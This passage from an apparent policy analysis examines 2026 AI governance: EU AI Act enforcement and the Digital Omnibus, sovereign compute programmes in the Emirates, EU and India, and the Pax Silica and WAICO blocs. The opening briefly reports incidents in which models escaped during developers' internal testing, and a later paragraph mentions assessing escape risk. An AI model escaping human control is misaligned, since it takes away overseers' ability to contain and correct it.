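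It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites say this puts the laboratories' internal tests out of reach. The Commission can point out that the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and that a model's escape arguably turns an internal test into one. The exemption is also a weak defence for any model already on sale, and both companies signed a Code that asks them to assess risks before and after release. But if the lawyers are right, European law does little to regulate the period in which a developer creates a model's dangerous abilities.

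In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and said Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission had announced no fines or restrictions. Using its strongest power against a closed model would hurt Europeans, because a hospital in Lyon would lose the model just as it lost Fable 5 in June. The developers know that the Commission has good reason to avoid this except in an emergency.

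The AI Office is also small. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030. For now, the Office relies on outsiders for some of its expertise. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models, has a contract to help it assess the risk that a model escapes human control, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises on enforcement and contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic.

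None of these powers requires a developer to offer Europeans a model. ENISA received Mythos 5 a month after the powers took effect, but Anthropic had invited the agency long before. The AI Office can demand access only to check a model's safety and its provider's compliance, so a European agency that wants to use a model to search its own networks for flaws still has to negotiate with the developer.

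### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Just before the new powers began, the EU postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. These rules had been due in August 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, most will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

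The delay mainly benefits companies that build or use such systems, many of them European. It did not change the duties for GPAI models or the starting date for enforcement. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more work, including sole supervision of many AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, so the AI Office supervises ChatGPT instead of national regulators doing so. It removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice binding on companies that hadn't signed it.

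The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn pictures of real people into sexual images without their consent, and AI systems that generate sexual images of children. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Politicians had pressed for it after xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of such images around the New Year. The Commission can act against a company that runs such a service, and app stores can remove the product. Someone who alters an open-weight image model at home is much harder to stop, and the police would have to rely on ordinary criminal law.

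### Italy and DeepSeek

On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. It acted under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, because the AI Act's enforcement powers did not exist yet. The authority had asked what personal data the chatbot collected, where DeepSeek stored it and whether the company used it for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. By then its app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

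The order applied to a service, and R1's weights stayed on Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. Italians could still download them or use a copy hosted by an American or European company. This hardly mattered for the authority's purpose, since a copy on a server in Milan sends nothing to China. But such an order would have been nearly useless if the complaint had been that R1 could help people write malware. The AI Act has the same weakness, because an order to recall Kimi K3.1 Pro could at most remove it from sites such as Hugging Face.

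In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a separate case against DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot's answers might be false. The authority closed the case after the company made binding commitments. A developer that first denies any presence in a country may still cooperate later if it wants customers there.

### Whether European rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more than following the strictest rule everywhere. For example, after companies rebuilt their personal data systems to comply with the GDPR, they had little reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. If the AI Act works this way, people in Indonesia or Peru would get some of its protection without their governments passing a law.

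Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument that the EU's rules won't raise standards elsewhere. A developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and everybody else the minimum. Maintaining two sets of documents is cheap compared with building the model. The opposing argument is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon would have to pay extra to produce a version for Brazil that doesn't refuse.

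Each argument applies to some of the duties. Protecting weights from theft benefits everyone, because a developer can't secure a model only in Europe. Testing before release also benefits everyone if the developer fixes the problems it finds in the model itself. But developers can easily switch other measures on or off by country, such as filters that run alongside a closed model and labels that tell users they are talking to a machine. Developers can also limit documentation to those entitled to it, though anyone in the world can read the public summary of training data. A Kenyan publisher could use the summary to check whether a developer had copied its newspapers.

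A third option is to withhold a product from the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, gives people and companies based in the EU no rights to the models that handle images as well as text. Europeans then go without both the model and the safety measures, and the model is released elsewhere without having to meet the European rules.

The AI Act's effect on foreign developers is hard to observe directly, because the biggest ones face similar demands at home. A California law, SB 53, sets safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York has also passed AI legislation, according to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft. If OpenAI tests its next model more thoroughly, the reason might be California's law rather than the AI Act. Developers also tested their models for dangerous abilities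 before either law applied.

Chatham House concludes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI", but this conclusion is mainly about governments. Many that might have copied the EU have instead avoided hard regulation or sought deals with Washington or Beijing. This is weak evidence about whether companies apply their European safety measures abroad. Testing that would require comparing the same model's behaviour in several markets.

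### American pressure and Leicht's objection

The US government objects to foreign rules for American technology companies. Stan points out that President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google, and a large fine under the AI Act could provoke the same response. In the autumn, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology, acknowledged that the United States opposes international AI rules, but she promised to keep seeking them and to keep enforcing the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The same newsletter reports that critics in Europe consider enforcement too slow and understaffed. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

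Some of the pressure on the Act has come from within the EU. According to Chatham House, France and Germany lobbied to weaken the requirements for the models that now count as GPAI because they worried about their own companies' competitiveness. Chatham House also cites a figure of $175 million for the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, up by more than half in four years.

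Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy in middle powers, thinks those countries should stop trying to constrain frontier developers through domestic law. As Schwab and colleagues describe the argument, Europe could regulate foreign technology companies in the past because few people outside the industry paid attention, but AI is now a strategic priority for Washington, which will resist. Leicht sees the AI Act's repeated delays as evidence that the approach has faltered, and he calls such regulation counterproductive. He thinks governments would do better to regulate how people and companies use AI within their borders.

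The record so far supports calling the Act "marginal" more than "counterproductive". The rules for frontier models took effect on time, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave the Commission documents before it could compel them to. No developer is known to have changed a model because the AI Office told it to. However, Meta's licence suggests that strict rules can reduce Europeans' choice. There is no good evidence that the Act delayed ENISA's access to Mythos, or that Washington was considering the Act when it cut off foreigners in June. A first large fine would be a better test of Leicht's claim, because it would show whether the United States retaliates and whether the Commission holds firm.

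Leicht's alternative also leaves a gap. A government that regulates only use can forbid a bank from letting a model decide on loans without human involvement, but it can't make the bank's supplier test the model for hacking skills or secure its weights. The supplier makes those decisions before the model reaches the country.

### Twenty jurisdictions

Few other governments have tried what the EU is doing. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty middle-power jurisdictions, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statutes, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions aimed at general-purpose AI. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, to test models or verify claims about them, and to report serious incidents, as well as prohibitions and ways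 of detecting breaches. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

Researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions, or about 84, were in binding law. The rest came from guidance, strategies and bills that had not passed. Only six of the 136 provisions on testing were binding.

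The study's main finding is that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. In one passage, however, Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. Under that article, companies are expected to make an effort to get certain high-impact systems certified. This is much weaker than the European duty to test, which may explain the inconsistency. South Korea does have binding rules that require developers to assess and manage risks, and it is the only jurisdiction in the sample besides the EU that uses a compute threshold.

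Even where governments test models, they can rarely act on the results. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's has enforcement powers. Britain's AISI, which tested the Kimi models, has no legal power over the developers it studies. Outside the EU, developers also have no binding duty to report serious incidents to the authorities, so the Indian or Australian government may learn of one from the news.

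The 22 percent figure doesn't describe the world as a whole, because the researchers chose their sample for variety. Their four categories favour the EU because they are based partly on the AI Act, and the study leaves out defence and national security. The researchers also counted provisions by section, so a long document can outweigh a short, forceful one. Most importantly, they coded what the texts require, not what companies do.

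Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A financial regulator's advice carries similar weight with the banks it supervises. The government also sets testing conditions for the AI it buys and requires a second check after a major update. These methods change behaviour without a statute, but they work best on companies that want a contract or need a licence. They reach a foreign developer mainly through its customers.

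### Kenya's bill

Kenya is an example of how far a smaller country might get in regulating AI. It has a national AI strategy, a code of practice and a 2026 bill, but no binding rules for general-purpose AI. The bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, let a regulator accredit outside auditors and require providers to assess their models' risks. As written, it is one of the most demanding texts in the study. It was still in committee at the end of July, as was a similarly ambitious Nigerian bill. Brazil's bill has been before its legislature for more than three years.

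If the bill passes, a foreign developer will weigh the cost of compliance against the value of the market. As an invented example, suppose the developer earns €5 billion a year in the EU and €10 million in Kenya, and that a separate audit and staff to deal with the regulator cost €20 million in either place. It would comply in Europe and might leave Kenya. A fine would make little difference, because the developer could leave before paying it. Kenyan banks and schools that depended on the model would then lose access to it, even though the law was meant to protect them.

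Kenya could give developers less reason to leave by imposing fewer new requirements. If it accepted the tests and incident reports that a developer already prepares for the AI Office, compliance might cost €1 million instead of €20 million, and staying would be profitable. Christoph expects other regulators to build on the EU's work if it produces useful information that they can apply in their own countries. But the AI Office has to keep much of what it receives confidential, so Kenya would need an agreement with Brussels to share the documents, or copies from the developer.

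## National AI programmes in the Emirates, the European Union and India

Kenya's bill might drive foreign developers away because the Kenyan market is small. Governments with more money can try to rely less on those developers by paying for data centres and models at home. The United Arab Emirates is building data centres with American partners, the European Union wants private companies to build them with public bodies as guaranteed customers, and India subsidises chips for developers who train models in Indian languages.

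### The Sovereign AI Index

CNAS counted 185 government projects in the August 2026 version of its Sovereign AI Index, which uses data up to June. To qualify, a project needs government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic compute, models or data. About 59 percent are for infrastructure, 32 percent for models and 9 percent for data. The projects come from 67 countries, two-fifths of which have only one, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

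Spending is much more concentrated. Ten countries account for about 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. The University of Cape Town, which is setting up shared AI computing for African researchers, has a grant of about $4.2 million for the equipment. CNAS warns that its totals mix announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so they don't measure how much anyone has built.

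About 63 percent of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. American companies therefore take part in at least half of the projects. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 percent since the April version. Governments may be relying more on local companies, or the newer projects may have published less about their suppliers. Even a data centre with no named partner needs chips, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology.

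### The Emirates

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the Emirati and American governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States. By BCG's count, five gigawatts is more than two-fifths of the EU's total data-centre capacity. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, with partners including OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

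The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is expected to cost $30 billion. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* reported on 8 December 2026 that the first two buildings were complete. They will provide 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the campus's planned total. Engineers are now testing the site before it goes into service, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

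Even once the data centres are built, their chips can be imported only under American export licences. 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 chips, at roughly two kilowatts each including cooling. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about a third of that number. The rest would need later licences or licences held by the American partners.

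In return for American technology, the Emirates also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It is unclear how far the commitment to cut ties extends to Chinese open-weight models. Four months after the deal, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Emirates has also trained models from scratch, including the Falcon series from a state-funded research institute.

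The partnership has also brought a military risk. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces then named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. The Straits Times reports that officials now expect to spread most of the campus across the country and may put some of it underground. G42 said that work was going as planned.

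### The EU's gigafactories

The European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories" on 30 July 2026. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven would have at least 600,000 chips in total. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful supercomputer the EU already supports, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

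The advertised investment in the EU's AI gigafactories is €30 billion, of which €20 billion should come from private investors and €10 billion from the EU and its member states. Only about €1 billion of the EU's share is firm. Open Future, a European group that campaigns for public digital infrastructure, explains in its essay *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that another €4 billion depends on the post-2027 EU budget.

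Public bodies promise to buy computing time once a site is running, but they won't pay for construction. The EU will spend no more than 17 percent of the cost of the site's computing equipment. If the equipment costs €4 billion, the EU will buy up to €680 million of computing time, and member states must at least match that. The operator must first borrow or raise the whole €4 billion, and must find other customers for most of the capacity. At the full 17 percent, the €1 billion the EU has firmly committed would support about €5.9 billion of equipment, and the Commission estimates that a single gigafactory needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion of investment. Most sites will therefore have to start small or wait for the next budget.

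The tender has been slow. An informal call for interest had drawn 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, but three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November no formal bids had arrived. The Commission extended the deadline to 3 December, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. Companies often bid at the last moment, so the lack of early bids may not mean much. The second extension is more significant. EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing body, moved the deadline for one of the tender's two lots to 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to commit money.

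One known bidder for an EU AI gigafactory is a group of five companies, including Nokia and the Swedish operator Telia, that wants to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). The EU plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and they are supposed to start operating within 18 months. No gigafactory has received money or installed chips yet, and most will probably not open before the second half of 2028.

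The chips will be mostly American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to make sure bidders can get chips, Quartz (2026) reports. In November 2025 Emmanuel Macron had called for sovereignty criteria in choosing gigafactories and for a European preference in public purchasing, according to a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The tender bars Chinese companies but admits American, British, Japanese and Indian ones, according to Economía Digital's *La Unión Europea veta a las empresas chinas en la carrera* (2026).

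Some of the customers may be American too. Open Future found that the rules let big foreign cloud companies serve as anchor customers, and that the services these companies sell from a gigafactory may be exempt from the gigafactory's sovereignty conditions. Bidders who depend on a few large customers must have a plan to attract more European ones over time. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google already lease much of the new data-centre space in Europe, because contracts with them let the owners recover their investment faster. A gigafactory built with public support could therefore end up hosting mainly American cloud services.

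### Mistral

Europe's best-known model developer, Mistral, raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, more than 30 times as much.

Mistral also sells computing power. It is building data centres in Europe with Nvidia, which CSET thinks could make it less dependent on American cloud companies. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a site near Paris. That is less than a fifth of the minimum for the smallest gigafactory. EU-based venture capital and private equity firms invested almost as much in American AI companies in 2025 ($6.2 billion) as in local ones ($6.8 billion), according to Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race?*.

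Other governments have come to rely on Mistral. Among the national model projects that disclose a foreign base model, Meta's Llama is the most common choice, and Mistral's models tie with Google's Gemma for second. CNAS counts five countries whose projects use Alibaba's Qwen. A government that wants an alternative to American and Chinese models can build on a French one, although Mistral trained it on American chips.

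### India

India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. CNAS reports that it is also one of the few places with working programmes for compute, models and data. Its main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years from 2024, an average of about 21 billion rupees a year. The government budgeted 20 billion for the financial year to March 2026 but later cut its estimate to eight billion. It set aside ten billion for the following year.

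Much of the money makes chips cheaper to rent. By early 2026 private data centres had made more than 38,000 chips available through the programme, and users paid an average of about 65 rupees (70 cents) an hour for each. At that price, renting the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $400,000 a year, compared with $1.1 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for a hospital in Recife. The government does not own the machines, so India gets the capacity quickly but must keep paying for the discount.

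The start-up Sarvam received subsidised access to 4,096 Nvidia chips. In 2025 it released a model built on one of Mistral's, and in February 2026, at an AI summit in Delhi, it presented a 105-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch. The government-funded BharatGen project presented Param2, a smaller model for Indian languages, at the same event. CNAS says that all the national models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier.

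India still relies largely on foreign cloud services and chips. CSET finds that much of the country's model development runs on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and that India depends on Nvidia and AMD for chips, although it has begun to design some of its own. CSET calls such arrangements "partial sovereignty". India can decide which languages its models are trained on and who may use the data, but it cannot replace the hardware without American approval.

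| | Emirates | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or budgeted | $30 billion for the first of five gigawatts | €30 billion, including €1 billion of firm EU money | 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) |
| Progress by December 2026 | First 200 megawatts built, not yet in service | No gigafactory chosen | Over 38,000 subsidised chips available |
| Models | Falcon, K2 Think | Mistral's models | Sarvam 105B, Param2 |
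| Still foreign | Chips, cloud services, several partners | Chips, possibly some large customers | Chips, much of the cloud |

### Why a fixed budget falls behind

A government with exactly enough money for one leading training run today could pay for only about a sixth of one in two years if its budget stayed the same. This assumes that the cost grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, the central estimate of a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues, so that a run costs 2.4² = 5.76 times as much after two years. Woodward and Rogoyski, who cite the study, put the annual growth factor between 2 and 3.5. At the low end of that range, the budget would cover a quarter of a run, and at the high end about a twelfth.

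Reproducing an existing ability takes less compute as developers find better methods. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At that rate, a model as good as today's best would need only an eighth as much compute in two years, which the government could easily afford.

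With its whole budget, it could do better than reproduce today's best model. After t years, it can match the frontier as it was L years earlier, where L satisfies

2.4^(t − L) = 2.83^L

The left side is what the leaders' run cost at that time, relative to the government's fixed budget. The right side is how many times cheaper better methods have since made that run, given that a cost that halves every eight months falls by a factor of 2.83 each year. Solving for L gives about 0.46t, so the government is 11 months behind after two years and 22 months behind after four. Its models keep improving, but it falls about five and a half months further behind the leaders every year, or between five and six and a half months across the full range of cost growth.

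To stop falling further behind, the government would have to increase its spending as fast as the leaders do. It would stay about 14 months behind if it always spent a tenth as much as they did, and about 29 months behind if it always spent a hundredth as much.

This calculation covers only the final training run, not failed experiments or salaries, and assumes that the government's engineers know the leaders' methods. Researchers at MIT argued in 2025 that the big efficiency gains come mainly in large models, which would put countries that train small ones at a disadvantage. But falling chip prices help latecomers, and so does training on the answers of better models. As a rough check, the formula would put China, which has about an eighth of America's compute, 13 months behind, but Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months. Skilled developers can evidently do better than the formula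 predicts, though few countries have as many of them as China.

### Running a model and training one

For many purposes, a government doesn't need to train a model near the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish control over inference, which means running a finished model, from control over training. They think most states can control inference, data and the rules for using models, but can't train models at the leaders' pace.

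If one copy of Kimi K3 needs 64 chips, even a 75,000-chip gigafactory could run more than 1,100 copies at once. A ministry could run a few copies for its own staff on a few hundred chips. Training a model well behind the frontier is also affordable. South Korea's A.X K1 was trained in about 73 days on up to 1,536 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost at most about $8 million, not counting experiments and staff.

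A national model that trails the frontier can still be the best choice for a particular job. Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton in Switzerland, fine-tuned the Swiss model Apertus to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout, although Apertus is well below the frontier in general. The canton also avoids sending the documents to a foreign company.

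Control over inference also depends on who runs the machines. Abu Dhabi's government has a "sovereign" cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and a budget of $3.54 billion. The data stays in the emirate, but Oracle operates the cloud. If Washington told Oracle to stop serving a foreign government, storing the data locally would not keep the service running. A company in Bangalore or Helsinki that owns its chips could keep using them after an export ban, at least until they broke or became too old.

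### Whether the programmes are worth the money

These programmes are mainly useful as a fallback. If the United States withdrew its closed models again, an Indian ministry could switch to Sarvam's model or to a downloaded one on subsidised chips. The replacement would be worse but good enough for most routine work. The ministry would need working machines and people who had already used the replacement, so a programme that had only been announced would not help.

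A second benefit is that engineers who have trained a model know how to test, adapt and repair one, even if their own is soon out of date. They may also be more likely to stay in their own countries than they once were. According to Stanford figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, though some may be going to other foreign countries instead.

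The evidence for bargaining power is weaker. The Emirates got its chips by promising investment and a break with China, which look more like concessions than uses of leverage. Its year-old agreement with Washington did not exempt Emirati users when the Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 cut off. CNAS does advise Washington to make access to American technology more predictable, arguing that no country will accept full dependence on it. If the administration took that advice, it would be the first clear sign that national programmes had changed American policy.

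The first objection is that the money may be wasted. If a gigafactory writes off €4 billion of computing equipment over five years, it loses €800 million a year whether anyone uses the chips. The EU's approach leaves most of that risk with private investors, but public bodies would still have to pay for the computing time they had promised to buy. Open Future questions whether European companies, researchers and governments will need this much computing. Language data gets little of the money. Only 5 percent of the new projects in the first half of 2026 were for data, though it is much cheaper than chips and Sunbird could reuse its Ugandan text with each new base model.

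CNAS makes the other main objection, that a country which builds data centres to escape American cloud companies comes to depend on another layer of American technology instead. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) adds that many governments want sovereign AI because they fear Washington will change the rules, but the administration offers them a version built on American chips, models and clouds.

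The objection is right about the dependence, but losing access to a model does harm sooner than losing the supply of new chips. The US Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Fable within hours. A ban on new chips would leave the installed ones working for years, which would give a government time to negotiate or find another supplier. India and the EU could gain that time if local companies own and run the machines. The Emirates will gain much less wherever an American company operates the service.

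## Pax Silica, the World AI Cooperation Organization and the United Nations

The United Arab Emirates and India both need American licences for the chips in their data centres. In early 2026 both joined Pax Silica, a group the US State Department launched in December 2025 for countries it wants in its AI supply chain. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July. Membership in either group may affect which chips, models and investment a country can get, though neither group regulates frontier models as the EU AI Act does.

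### What Pax Silica members sign

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the first Pax Silica declaration on 12 December 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and frontier models. Signatories agree to reduce "excessive dependencies", cooperate in keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands and act against unfair dumping. They also say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, which commits them only to try. The declaration has no procedure for a country that thinks another has broken this promise.

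The promise did not protect British, Japanese and South Korean users in June, when they and all other foreigners lost access to Fable 5, the best American model on general sale, for 18 days. The State Department held its second Pax Silica summit during that time. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that ten more countries joined that week and that nearly three dozen signed a separate statement on AI policy. Citizens of these countries were still barred from Fable 5.

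The separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, favours "pro-innovation" regulation, more cross-border investment and wider access to compute. Signatories will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", meaning the whole set of chips, networks, models and applications. A signatory could still pass a law as demanding as Kenya's bill, though American officials could cite the statement against it.

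By August, 25 countries had signed the declaration and 35 had signed the statement, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but lists the usual criticisms: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, makes the case for it in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He argues that America's opponents have turned supply chains into tools of coercion, with dependency "used as a leash", presumably referring to China's hold on minerals such as gallium. He also argues that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". His complaint about coercion is close to what French politicians said about the United States in June, and an American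 default would not reassure them.

Ten members went further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of the five groups is specifically about testing models for dangerous abilities, and no African or Latin American country signed. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by China's Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle".

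The practical benefits are modest so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department said in March it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but public records do not show how much of that Congress has provided or the department has spent. The full amount would cover less than 1 percent of the cost of the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE. A second project offers up to $50 million for a system that would verify cargo with AI, starting in Panama, although the public listing shows $0 in total funding. Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) also reports an economic zone in the Philippines and a manufacturing curriculum designed with Stanford University.

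The Philippine zone has met the most resistance. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against the proposed hub, which would be the size of about 3,000 football fields. Their government had joined the coalition, but residents near the site would have to put up with the construction.

### The American AI Exports Program

Unlike Pax Silica, which is an agreement between governments, the American AI Exports Program is closer to a sales campaign. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create it. Under the executive order, groups of companies propose complete packages that include chips, data-centre services, data systems, models, security and applications for fields such as health or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to. The government can support the packages it selects with loans,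 guarantees, insurance and feasibility studies.

A health ministry in a poor country could gain a lot from this. It may be unable to borrow cheaply for a data centre, and it may have nobody who can make one company's chips work with another's software. A package would deal with both problems. But the ministry would get every layer from companies under American jurisdiction, so one order from the Commerce Department could affect every layer. In February 2026 the administration said it would also include companies from partner countries in the packages. That might let an Indian ministry combine American chips with Sarvam's model, which would keep at least the model under Indian control.

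The buyer does not help write the programme's conditions. It has influence because it can refuse the package, which is easier if someone else is offering one.

### The organization founded in Shanghai

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. China had proposed the organization a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join until the signing. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and 12 Asian countries, which makes 29 with China counted separately. No member of the European Union is on the list.

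The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, work through "extensive consultation" and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The organisation has a treaty and a headquarters, so it is more formal than Pax Silica, but this doesn't make its members' duties heavier. Xinhua's account mentions no obligation to test a model, publish its weights or report an accident.

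Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and told the conference the next day that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". He was talking about AI in general, but his remark fit China's case for WAICO.

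Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* says WAICO is meant to support AI training in poor countries, and reports that academics disagree about how far it will extend China's influence. Under China's draft export controls, members would also get extra help with licences. That help would give them a reason not to antagonise Beijing, and it could become the most valuable benefit of membership if Beijing ever starts refusing licences for open models.

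### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026. Three weeks later Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at the Shanghai conference, opened his speech in Mandarin and said that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI.

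Kazakhstan gets most of what it needs for AI from American companies. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an export licence. The two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, use weights published by Meta. At Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city, the government and an American developer, Firebird, plan a $10 billion data-centre site with 100,000 chips. The minister hopes to have 186 megawatts running in 2027. At two kilowatts per chip, that would power about 93,000 chips, nearly the whole plan, and those chips would need export licences that the US government can refuse.

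China offers Kazakhstan money and a large market next door. Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion there in 2025, local officials told the Associated Press (*As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, AsiaOne, 2026). Kazakhstan also hopes WAICO will give it a voice in setting AI standards. In return, it can offer both the US and China critical minerals and cheap electricity. "Everyone is hedging," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, who also called the country's position "very precarious".

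Washington objected within weeks. In August Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI policy statement, according to *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition* in The Jerusalem Post. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft said. It said a country could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could not find out when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the wording first.

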